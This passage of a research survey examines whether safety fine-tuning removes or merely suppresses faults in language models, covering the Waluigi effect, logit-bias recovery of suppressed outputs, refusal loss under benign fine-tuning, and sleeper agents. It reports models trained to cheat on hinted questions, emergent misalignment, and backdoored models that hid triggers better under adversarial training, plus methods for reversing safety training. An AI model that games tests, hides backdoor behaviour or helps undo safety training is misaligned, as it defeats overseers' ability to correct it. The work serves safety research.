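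Bach and colleagues also checked whether these large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pre-trained ones. In the last layer, they pointed that way slightly more than moderate gradients did. In one set of Qwen's weights, for example, the cosine similarity was 0.119 versus 0.104. There was no difference in the middle layers. Many of the large-gradient examples required much shorter answers than a chatbot usually gives, so a change in format may explain some of the movement.

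### The Waluigi effect

Nardo (2023) argues in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)* that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. The proposed effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi.

In this argument, a chatbot is a character in a text. The model infers from the conversation so far what kind of character is speaking, and its output is a weighted mixture of what the possible characters would say. A chatbot that has been polite might be a sincerely polite character (a "Luigi") or one that is only pretending to be polite (a "Waluigi").

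Nardo gives several reasons why training for a Luigi would also make a Waluigi more available. In ordinary text, rules often appear near examples of people breaking them. If a forum bans discussion of pink elephants, a reader will suspect that its members have been discussing them. Stories also tend to give their heroes opponents with the opposite traits. Finally, specifying a character's traits takes much more information than reversing them, so once training has made the model represent a polite, honest assistant in detail, a small change is enough to specify a rude, dishonest one.

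Nardo also conjectures that chatbots tend to turn into a Waluigi during a conversation and remain one. A rude reply rules out a character who is always polite, but a character who is only pretending to be polite can also give polite replies. Human feedback would not solve this, because people would rate a convincing pretender as highly as a sincere assistant. The main example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile in several published conversations in early 2023 and did not become friendly again.

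### Objections to the argument

The claim about collapse does not follow from the premises. Suppose that a Luigi is always polite, a Waluigi is polite half of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each polite reply halves the odds that the speaker is a Waluigi. The chance of ever seeing a rude reply never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation continues, because that was the initial chance of a Waluigi.

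One response is that a model can use only a limited amount of text at once. If it used only the last ten replies, the probability of a Waluigi would never fall below 1 in 1,025, so a rude reply would come eventually. But the average wait would be about 2,000 replies, and it would double with each extra reply the model could use. At 50 replies, the wait would be about two million billion. Nardo later accepted that a collapse is not inevitable.

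If a Waluigi is sometimes rude during training, penalising rudeness will make that character less likely. The argument that human feedback cannot remove Waluigis therefore holds only for those that behave perfectly throughout training.

The argument about reversing traits is also weaker for a model that can already display the opposite trait. Pre-training exposes a model to plenty of rude text, so it can write rudely without first learning to be a polite assistant. The argument is more plausible for unusual characters that the model could not easily represent before fine-tuning. And many traits have no single opposite. The opposite of a cautious doctor could be a reckless doctor, a quack or a poisoner.

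Fiction may also be a poor guide to how chatbots behave. A model trained on many conversations in which an assistant remains helpful can learn that assistants do not usually turn out to be villains. Poor fine-tuning might have caused Bing's behaviour, and ChatGPT's training seemed to many users to make it harder to provoke.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the idea. It treats a model's output distribution as a combination of several personas' distributions, and studies how the personas change under constraints on the combined distribution. For example, if the combination has to stay the same while one persona becomes friendlier, another has to become less friendly to compensate. This shows how a Waluigi could arise, but fine-tuning is meant to change the combined distribution rather than hold it fixed.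 Experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in real models.

### Persona features

Some of those experiments come from research on emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports this effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on incorrect answers in a single field. For example, a version trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

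The researchers examined GPT-4o's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates them into many directions, called features, which people can often interpret. They fitted it to the pre-trained model underlying GPT-4o. One feature became much more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable people, including war criminals and fictional villains, so they called it the "misaligned persona" feature.

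Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, though some were incoherent. Weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions and nearly eliminated it in one trained on insecure code. In the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI fine-tuned for ChatGPT, the feature was most active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) that asked the model to adopt an abnormal persona.

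This supports Nardo's premise that a model can represent kinds of character and that a change of character can alter its behaviour broadly. But the feature seems to have come from pre-training, not from training the model to be good. The researchers expected this, so they fitted the autoencoder to the pre-trained model. Safety training may therefore fail to remove a villain character that the model learned in pre-training.

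The misaligned persona was also easy to leave. OpenAI took the version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After only 120 examples, its measured misalignment had fallen to zero. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that bad states reverse quickly, and it is hard to square with the idea that a model becomes stuck once it turns into a Waluigi. (GPT-4o had been a well-behaved assistant before the experiment, so rehearsal priming may have helped it recover.)

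### Has the opposite become easier?

The simple formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose someone trains both customer-service models on insults in equally small steps, starting from an insult rate of 5% for the original and 0.1% for the penalised model. If training can move the logits independently, the penalised model needs about twice as many steps to reach 50%. The penalty therefore makes insults harder to teach, although training can still undo it quickly.

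A penalty that also narrows the model's other outputs can make the penalised behaviour quicker to train in than it was before the penalty. Suppose the original model spreads its acceptable replies over a great many phrasings, and that training cuts insults from 5% to 1% but also makes every acceptable reply the same stock sentence. Each step of training on insults lowers a competing reply's logit in proportion to its probability, so the stock sentence's logit falls quickly, while those of the original model's many rare phrasings barely change. In this example, the penalised model reaches an insult rate of 50% in about a quarter fewer steps than the original. This is a possible mechanism for the Waluigi effect that doesn't require hidden characters, but it depends on very narrow training.

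Ji and colleagues' film-review and safety experiments come closest to showing such an effect in real models, since more positive training led to worse behaviour after the same negative training. However, every model they compared had been trained on at least 1,000 positive examples. Without a comparison to a model that had no positive training, their results do not show that the opposite behaviour became easier to train than it was originally.

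OpenAI made a more direct comparison using two versions of its reasoning model o3-mini, one trained to refuse harmful requests and a "helpful-only" version without that training. It then used reinforcement learning to reward both versions for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code. Both became more broadly misaligned, but the effect was stronger in the helpful-only version. This suggests that learning to refuse had not made harmful behaviour easier to elicit.

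This is evidence against the Waluigi effect, though from only one pair of models. The training rewarded wrong answers and insecure code, which are not the exact opposite of refusing harmful requests. Refusal training might also have made some bad outputs too rare for the reward to strengthen. If so, supervised fine-tuning on written examples could give a different result.

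## Can a logit bias bring back a suppressed output?

When retraining brings a behaviour back, it can be hard to tell whether the model had kept the behaviour or learned it again. A logit bias avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights. It can easily restore a single suppressed token, but a whole behaviour is much harder to restore.

### The arithmetic for one token

Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its exponential in the softmax formula by e^b and leaves the other exponentials unchanged. If the token's probability goes from p to p′, its odds therefore change by the same factor:

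p′ / (1 − p′) = e^b × p / (1 − p)

Suppose training has suppressed a one-token output to a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. A bias of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises the probability to 12.9%. A bias of 6.9 raises it to 50%, and 11.5 raises it to 99%. If training had pushed the token down to one in a million, a bias of 5 would raise it to only 0.015%, and reaching 50% would take a bias of 13.8.

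At the ideal optimum, a penalty on a one-token output is equivalent to a negative logit bias. In the customer-service example, the penalty divided the odds of an insult by e⁴. If every reply were a single token, a bias of +4 on the insult would restore the original rate of 5% exactly. A larger bias would overshoot that rate, as a flipped reward can. A high rate under a strong bias doesn't show that training suppressed the output, since a bias of +5 would also raise an unpenalised token from 5% to 89%.

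### Why a behaviour is harder to recover than a token

A model can begin an insult in many ways. Suppose the 0.1% chance of an insult is spread evenly over ten opening tokens. A bias of 5 on one of them raises the total insult rate to only 1.6%, while the same bias on all ten raises it to 12.9%. People who use a bias to block a word have the same problem. OpenAI's help page on logit bias warns that a discouraged word can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens. In its example, a model that can't write "pot" may write "saucepan".

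Most behaviours also take many tokens. If a penalty has lowered the probability of only the first token of an insult, a bias on that token may be enough. But suppose the penalty has cut the probability of each of twenty tokens from 95% to 50%. The probability of the whole insult then falls from 36% to about one in a million, although no single token is rare. Adding the same bias to all twenty tokens makes them more likely than other words, but it leaves their odds relative to one another unchanged, so the model still has to put them in the right order.

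A fixed bias also acts at every step, including those where the token doesn't belong, so a large bias damages fluency. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% at each position in a twenty-token sentence. About 2% of sentences contain it without a bias, but a bias of 5 raises this to 94%, and the token then appears 2.6 times per sentence on average. OpenAI advises developers to try a smaller value if a word repeats too often. Its interface accepts values up to 100, which an earlier version of its help page described as "exclusive selection" of the token.

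### The right shift depends on the text so far

Cohen and colleagues make this last difficulty exact. They start from the optimum under a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of each complete output by exp(r/β) and rescales, and work out what this does to the next token. If h is the prompt and the text so far, the optimum adds the following shift to the reference model's logit for token v:

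s(h, v) = log E[exp(r/β)]

E is the average over all the ways the reference model might continue after v. The optimum is therefore a logit shift, but the shift depends on the prompt and everything written after it.

In the customer-service example, let q be the chance that the reply contains an insult if v comes next. With a reward of −1 for insults and β = 0.25, the shift is log(1 − q + q e⁻⁴). The values of q below are invented for illustration.

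| Text so far | Next token | q | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | "You" | 10% | −0.1 |
| "You" | "idiot" | 100% | −4 |
| "Your order includes the" | "idiot" (as in "idiot's guide") | 0% | 0 |
| A complete insult | Any token | 100% | −4 for every token |

The penalty barely affects "You", which begins many harmless replies, and falls almost entirely on the word that makes the reply an insult. Once the insult is complete, every token's logit shifts by the same amount and softmax cancels the shift, so the ideal penalty doesn't change how the model continues.

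Subtracting s at every step would turn the penalised model back into its reference model. Cohen and colleagues prove that a single fixed vector can match the ideal shift if the shift factorises, meaning that it splits into a part that depends only on the token and a part that depends only on the text so far:

s(h, v) = δ(v) + c(h)

Softmax cancels c(h), so an operator would only need to add δ. But the shifts in the table don't split into δ and c(h). Undoing the penalty takes +4 on "idiot" after "You" and no change to the same token in a book order. A fixed bias of +4 would bring back the insults but also insert "idiot" into some book orders. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, derive the same kind of token-by-token shift for right-or-wrong rewards and note that it need not have a common direction across contexts.

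### How much a fixed vector achieves

Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a fixed vector improves the average reward. The bound is a gain term minus an error term. The gain term grows with how much the reward varies among the model's own answers to a prompt, because the average can't improve if every answer scores the same. The error term grows with the worst mismatch between the fixed vector and the ideal shift, and with the square root of the answer's length.

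The theorem's condition is hard to meet. For a right-or-wrong reward and answers of 1,024 tokens, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the mismatch is below about 0.02. In the "idiot" example, any fixed vector is off by about 2 or more in at least one of the two contexts. A bias may still help when the mismatch is above the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The experiments tested whether a fixed vector, estimated from the model's own graded answers and added at every step, could improve ordinary performance. They did not study suppressed behaviour. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that gain was only three of 45 questions, and the margin of error was 13 points either way. Light fine-tuning with reinforcement learning got one more question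 right.

The vector learned on MATH mostly changed the form of the answers. It made strings that end an answer, mathematical formatting and openings such as "Solution" more likely, and words such as "Question" and "Lesson" less likely. After those discouraged words, the model tended to drift into text resembling a web page of exercises. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a fixed bias can't supply correct reasoning or determine which steps a problem needs.

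A second experiment, which rewarded short answers, shows the same limit. The bias cut Llama's average answer on MATH from 941 tokens to 864, while fine-tuning cut it to 466. For Qwen3-4B, the bias cut the average of 1,018 tokens by less than one, while fine-tuning cut it to 276.

### When a few tokens hold an ability back

A fixed bias can do much more if only a few tokens keep the model from using an ability it already has. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, though no penalty had suppressed the ability there. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which they added to the output of the last layer. No later layer processes this vector, so it works much like a fixed logit bias. It closed more than half of the performance gap between the base model and the fully trained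 one.

The vector mostly affected the first word of the answer, where it made "To" more likely. Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, leaving the model to write the rest of the answer itself. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the favoured opening was "Step". When the model always chose its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector stays active after the first token and so disturbs later steps.

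Cai and colleagues found a similar weakness near the output. They trained fixed vectors to imitate models trained with reinforcement learning. One vector at each chosen layer recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. A vector at a single layer worked well in the lower and middle layers but poorly near the output. Letting the vector's strength vary from token to token improved performance there. The learned strengths clustered near 0 and 1, so the vector was nearly off for some tokens and fully on for others. A control with as many parameters but a constant strength did not bring the same improvement.

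A likely reason is that later layers can turn a fixed change to the hidden state into a different logit shift in each context, while a logit bias is added after the last layer and shifts the logits by the same amount every time. This may partly explain why Arditi and colleagues stopped refusals across so many different requests by removing one direction from the hidden states. But fixed vectors did much worse at imitating a model that had not come from reinforcement learning and whose outputs were further from the original model's, so they may not capture, or undo, every kind of fine-tuning.

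A small logit bias is most likely to bring back a suppressed output when safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. *Derailing Non-Answers via Logit Suppression at Output Subspace Boundaries* (2025) reports that changing token probabilities during generation reduced refusals in some censored models.

### What a bias cannot recover

A bias can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Suppose a model has never seen a certain ten-digit number and gives each digit a 10% chance at every position. It will produce the number once in ten billion attempts on average. If the number contains each digit exactly once, no fixed bias on the digits can improve those odds, because favouring one digit makes the others less likely in the positions where they belong.

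Someone who already knew the number could force the model to produce it by choosing a new bias for every digit, but the number would then have come from that person. Any output that requires the operator to steer every token is likewise little evidence of what the model knew. But if a small bias on one token leads to a page of accurate text, the text must have come from the model. Failure to recover an output is also ambiguous, because the model may have the ability but need a bias that varies with context.

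### Shifts taken from a second model

Researchers have long used a second model to calculate context-dependent logit shifts, an approach that *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) traces to a 2021 method for controlling toxicity in generated text. In *Emulated Disalignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the approach can also reverse safety training, using the differences between the output distributions of older open base models and their safety-trained versions.

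The same information helps people check models for hidden faults. *Diff Mining* compares a fine-tuned model's logits with those of its base model to find the tokens that training amplified or suppressed. These tokens show up even in text unrelated to the training. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates the differences between models so that rare faults become common enough to notice before release. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses this amplification to estimate how often failures still occur after fine-tuning has suppressed them. It points out that the suppression is recorded in how fine-tuning changed the model's next-token probabilities.

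### Who can set a logit bias

As of December 2026, OpenAI still offers logit bias, but only on "supported Chat Completions models". Chat Completions is the older of its two main interfaces for generating text. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

OpenAI has restricted related controls on its recent models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not let developers change the two main settings for random sampling or see the log probabilities of tokens. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers should remove these options from requests to any GPT-6 model in reasoning mode. The document doesn't mention logit bias, so it's unclear whether these models accept one. Without log probabilities, a developer has to sample repeatedly to estimate how unlikely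 a suppressed token is, which is slow if the token appears once in a million attempts.

Other services and programs are less restrictive. Cohen and colleagues cite documentation for logit bias from two hosting services (Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Fireworks AI) and four programs for running open models (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and LM Studio). A provider's restrictions apply only to the models it hosts, so anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can change its logits at every step.

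## Does later training bring back what safety fine-tuning suppressed?

After developers fix a fault in a model, they or their customers usually fine-tune it further for coding, customer service or some other job, and each round changes weights that the fix may depend on. A suppressed behaviour can then return in two ways. In targeted reactivation, the new training data contain examples of the behaviour. In incidental reactivation, the data are unrelated to it. Targeted reactivation is the harsher test of the fix, but incidental reactivation can bring the behaviour back without the developer expecting or wanting it.

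He and colleagues tested both in November 2026, using models with a known fault that they had suppressed by several methods.

### Two planted faults

The model described at the start learned to cheat from 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four fifths of which came with a hint pointing to a random wrong option. The hint might be a claim that a researcher at MIT had confirmed the answer, or a line of code that seemed to come from the grading software. In the training answers, the reasoning started normally, mentioned the hint partway through, and ended with the option the hint pointed to.

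The "exploit rate" is the share of questions that a model gets right without a hint but answers with the planted option when given a hint. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate rose from 26.1% to 70.3%. An ordinary model therefore already follows such hints about a quarter of the time, and we should read the later results with that baseline in mind.

The other fault has no such trigger. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which produced emergent misalignment. For example, the model suggested expired medicines to a bored user. They asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and an automatic judge rated 29.5% of the answers as misaligned, compared with about 1.5% for the original model.

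To correct the cheating, the researchers could target it directly with 1,000 new questions containing misleading hints, each question paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. They had no equally targeted examples for the broad misalignment, so they used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

### Practising recovery

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on these good answers with GRPO and gradient ascent. In GRPO, the right option received a reward of +1 and the planted option −1, except for the broad fault, where the reward was the judge's score. For gradient ascent, they used the examples that had taught the fault, while also training normally on clean examples to protect the model's other abilities.

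He and colleagues also propose a method called Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL). Before training, the faulty model writes many answers to each prompt, and the researchers keep the bad ones. During training, they cut a bad answer off at a random point, have the model continue from there, and reward or penalise only the continuation. The model also answers ordinary prompts from the beginning, as in GRPO.

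PEARL addresses a weakness in ordinary training, which rarely covers the middle of a bad answer and so produces shallow refusals. Later training may undo these refusals just by making the bad opening likely again. If the model has also learned to abandon a bad answer at many points after the opening, later training has more to reverse.

The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs. Retraining on cheating examples and retraining on reasoning examples each started from the newly suppressed model.

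| Suppression method | Before retraining | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples | 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

All three methods cut cheating to well below the original model's 26.1%, and accuracy on questions without hints stayed at 56% to 59%, close to the original 57.5%. Gradient ascent did much worse, leaving the exploit rate at 44.7%.

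The smaller Qwen3-4B was harder to repair. GRPO alone left its exploit rate at 74.8% and cut its accuracy without hints to 25.1%. The sampling limit applied here too, because the model rarely gave a normal answer for the reward to strengthen. Supervised fine-tuning before GRPO lowered the exploit rate to 1.3%, but accuracy was 40.8%, below the 47.4% reached with supervised fine-tuning alone. PEARL lowered the exploit rate to 1.6% without prior supervised fine-tuning and kept accuracy at 49.7%.

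A model could also learn to change its final answer while its reasoning still followed the hint. To check for this, He and colleagues examined answers to 30 questions with hints. In the faulty model, the reasoning pointed to the planted option in 33% of the answers that ended correctly. Every suppression method reduced this to 7% or less.

### Retraining on the old fault

Training GPT-OSS-20B on 500 cheating examples had little effect, but training it on 2,000 brought much of the cheating back. The cheating rate ended up higher than the original model's after supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, and slightly lower after PEARL.

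PEARL's advantage here seems to come from having suppressed the cheating further before the later training. The 2,000 examples multiplied the odds of cheating by about fourteen in the PEARL model, compared with about nine in the model suppressed with supervised fine-tuning.

On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning lasted better than PEARL. Both models had an exploit rate of about 7.5% after training on 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the rate was much lower in the supervised model. He et al. suggest that supervised examples work well when they can target a narrow trigger directly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of examples did worse than PEARL on the larger model.

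PEARL had a much clearer advantage with the broad fault. The researchers retrained each suppressed model on insecure code for up to three passes through the 6,000 examples. For comparison, they gave the same training to the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had never been misaligned. In this table, GRPO and PEARL both followed a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Misaligned answers before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
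|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Later training on all 18,000 examples multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 4.4 in models first trained with supervised fine-tuning, 2.1 in those trained with GRPO and 1.6 in those trained with PEARL. PEARL also lowered the starting rate of misaligned answers.

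The original model had never had the fault, and its odds of a misaligned answer rose about 25-fold. Every suppressed model in the table learned the fault more slowly. If the fault had still been present in those models, we would expect it to return faster than the original model learned it. The 14.8% result after supervised fine-tuning shows that a repaired model can become misaligned again, but it is not evidence that the old misalignment survived.

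Slower relearning doesn't prove that the fault was removed. The suppressed models had also trained on 500 safety examples, or on rewards for safe answers, which may have made them resist any bad training. A fairer comparison would give the original model the same safety training before fine-tuning it on the insecure code. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that a surviving trace of the fault speeds up relearning while the safety training slows it by more.

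### Is PEARL's advantage real?

PEARL generates up to three times as many answers per prompt as GRPO, so it might do better because it trains on more answers. When He and colleagues ran GRPO with the same number of answers as PEARL, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, misalignment after 18,000 examples was 1.5%, compared with 0.12% for PEARL. With a third as many answers, GRPO had reached 3.2%. The extra answers therefore explain part of the difference, but not all.

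Exposure to half-finished bad answers during training is not enough by itself to stop the bad behaviour from returning. Another comparison used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same bad beginnings, each followed by a fixed sentence of correction and a good answer. On GPT-OSS-20B, cheating returned to 35.4%, almost the same as after plain supervised fine-tuning, and broad misalignment returned to 12.5%. The model seems to benefit more from generating its own corrections than from copying supplied ones.

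GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's reward and judged the results, so training could have improved PEARL's scores from that judge without reducing misalignment. Three other judges gave similar verdicts. After 18,000 examples, they rated 0.5% or less of the PEARL model's answers as misaligned, compared with 13% to 17% after supervised fine-tuning. On 48 further questions, the figures were 2.0% for PEARL and 10.4% for supervised fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller on Qwen3-8B, where GRPO also kept misalignment at about 2% or less.

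### Training on unrelated data

To test for incidental reactivation, He and colleagues used 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B roughly doubled with all three methods, so PEARL's advantage again came from its lower starting point. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose from 5.9% to 11.1%, or about five more wrong answers among some 110 questions. The model had lost some of its new resistance to hints, but its rate was still far below the original model's 26.1%.

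On Qwen3-4B, the same data barely changed the rate for the model with supervised fine-tuning (3.9% to 4.5%) but raised PEARL's from 1.6% to 4.0%. In the model that GRPO had failed to repair, the rate fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. Reasoning examples can evidently weaken a successful fix and also repair a failed one, perhaps because they teach the model to work out its answers.

Broad misalignment did not come back. After supervised fine-tuning, reasoning data reduced it further, from 3.6% to 0.9%, and it stayed below 1% with GRPO and PEARL. So unrelated training does not always revive a suppressed behaviour, and its effect depends on what the new data reinforce.

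### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Refusals survive later training less well. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on two public datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5.

After one pass through the harmless data, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst score rose from about 5% to 32% with one collection and 24% with the other. For Llama-2, it rose from under 1% to 16% and 12%. Training on a few openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share much further, to around 90%. Adding refusals to the harmless data only partly prevented the increase, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's share was still about 20% with as many as 1,000 refusals.

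Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model might forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be helpful might conflict directly with training it to refuse. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested one form of forgetting, in which the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

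Researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on general instructions weakened refusals the most, and training on coding instructions also weakened them in most models. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not, although the mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed compliance, by as much as 26 points.

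Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones. They trained linear probes to separate the two kinds of request in each original model, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions without retraining them. At the last token of the request, the probes worked about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

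At the last token before the answer begins, by contrast, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the other versions. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and the harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest.

This counts against the kind of forgetting that Cao and colleagues tested. The fine-tuned models still encoded that a request was harmful, but this information had less influence on how the answer began. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns this information into a refusal, and suggests that this is also why refusals are easy to recover.

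Probes are only indirect evidence, and these did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources. On those requests, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the original separation at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shift before the answer causes the loss of refusals.

### Why some data do more damage

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits on how much safety a model can lose. Suppose a developer prevents the weights from moving further than a distance ε from the safety-trained ones. Then

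G_after ≤ G_before + L ε

G is the safety gap, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the intended safe answers. L is the maximum rate at which that gap can change near the safety-trained weights. The larger L is, the more a small change to the weights can widen the gap.

Developers can instead add safety examples to the new training data and give them a weight of λ. In this case, Chen and colleagues bound the performance lost on the new task:

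Lost performance ≤ λ Σ p(x) KL(safe answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

The sum covers only prompts x that appear in both datasets, and p(x) is how often x appears in the safety data. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero and the model can in principle learn both. The datasets conflict when they give different answers to the same prompt.

This might help to explain why training on general instructions weakens refusals more than training on mathematics problems does, since general instructions look more like the requests that safety training covers. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes that a model can learn each set of answers exactly and without side effects, whereas a real network also changes its answers to prompts that merely resemble the training data. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used general instruction data in place of safety data, and measured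 the loss instead of refusals.

Other safety training has lasted better. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used DPO to train models that act through software tools, where safety means not taking harmful actions. The effects of safety training largely persisted through further DPO for helpfulness. Across all the training schemes, safer models tended to be less helpful, and training for both goals at once did not avoid this trade-off.

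### When a safety score measures lost ability

Some reported losses of safety are really losses of ability. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026).

Training on multiple-choice science questions taught Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B to answer everything with a single letter. An automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The share of replies it marked as harmful therefore rose from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B, although the models had not become more willing to help with crimes.

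A model can also look safer than it is because it has lost ability. This happened when gradient ascent suppressed cheating in Qwen3-4B. When He and colleagues retrained models suppressed this way, normal ability came back, and cheating kept rising with more training. Judged on cheating alone, gradient ascent would have looked like the best method on that model before retraining and a fragile one afterwards.

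The result also depends on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics made it safer on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. In the two larger models, it usually ended near its original level.

These problems weaken the claim that harmless fine-tuning always makes models less safe, but they don't account for the 2023 result. Qi and colleagues trained on general instructions with full written answers, which are unlikely to make a model answer only in single letters. Cao and colleagues put incoherent replies in a separate category and still found weaker refusals in 84 versions. Their two judges gave the same verdict on compliance for 98.7% of replies after light fine-tuning and 93.3% after fine-tuning all the weights.

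### Faults that safety training never reached

A fault can also seem to return when it never went away. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), for example, trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they hid the behaviour better.

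Part of the reason is that if no training prompt contains the trigger, the model never produces the bad output during training, so nothing penalises it. The cheating model of He and colleagues also has a trigger, but they knew the trigger and could write 1,000 examples that contained it. Their results therefore apply to faults that a developer has already found.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied tool-using models with planted triggers and found that ordinary later fine-tuning sometimes erased the hidden behaviour, sometimes left it fully or partly intact, and sometimes rerouted it.

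Something similar can happen when nobody has planted a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in a realistic training pipeline. The models had learned to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning, and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. A developer who tested only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

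Dubiński and colleagues found a milder version of this in GPT-4o. They trained it on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, it almost never gave misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked for an answer in the form of Python code, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

When insecure code made up 20% of a single training set, mixed in with good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions in the code format. Training on good examples after the bad ones therefore suppressed the misalignment much more thoroughly than mixing the two, although the difference would hardly have shown up on standard questions.

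This also limits what we can conclude about PEARL. The eight questions that He and colleagues mainly used to measure broad misalignment contain no coding cues. A model that gives almost no misaligned answers to these questions might still give some when a prompt resembles the insecure code that caused the misalignment.

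## Does unlearning remove what safety training only suppresses?

Safety training mainly changes what a model tends to write, whereas unlearning is meant to remove the underlying knowledge. Standard unlearning methods have mostly failed to remove knowledge learned in pre-training. A few methods published in 2026 do much better, but it is less clear whether they removed the knowledge or only prevented its recovery.

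Developers who want a model to forget something define a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. Perfect unlearning would produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. Researchers can check this for a small classifier by training another from scratch without the forget set and comparing the two. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* notes that retraining is too expensive for modern language models, so most studies rely on indirect measures.

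### Three ways to make a model forget

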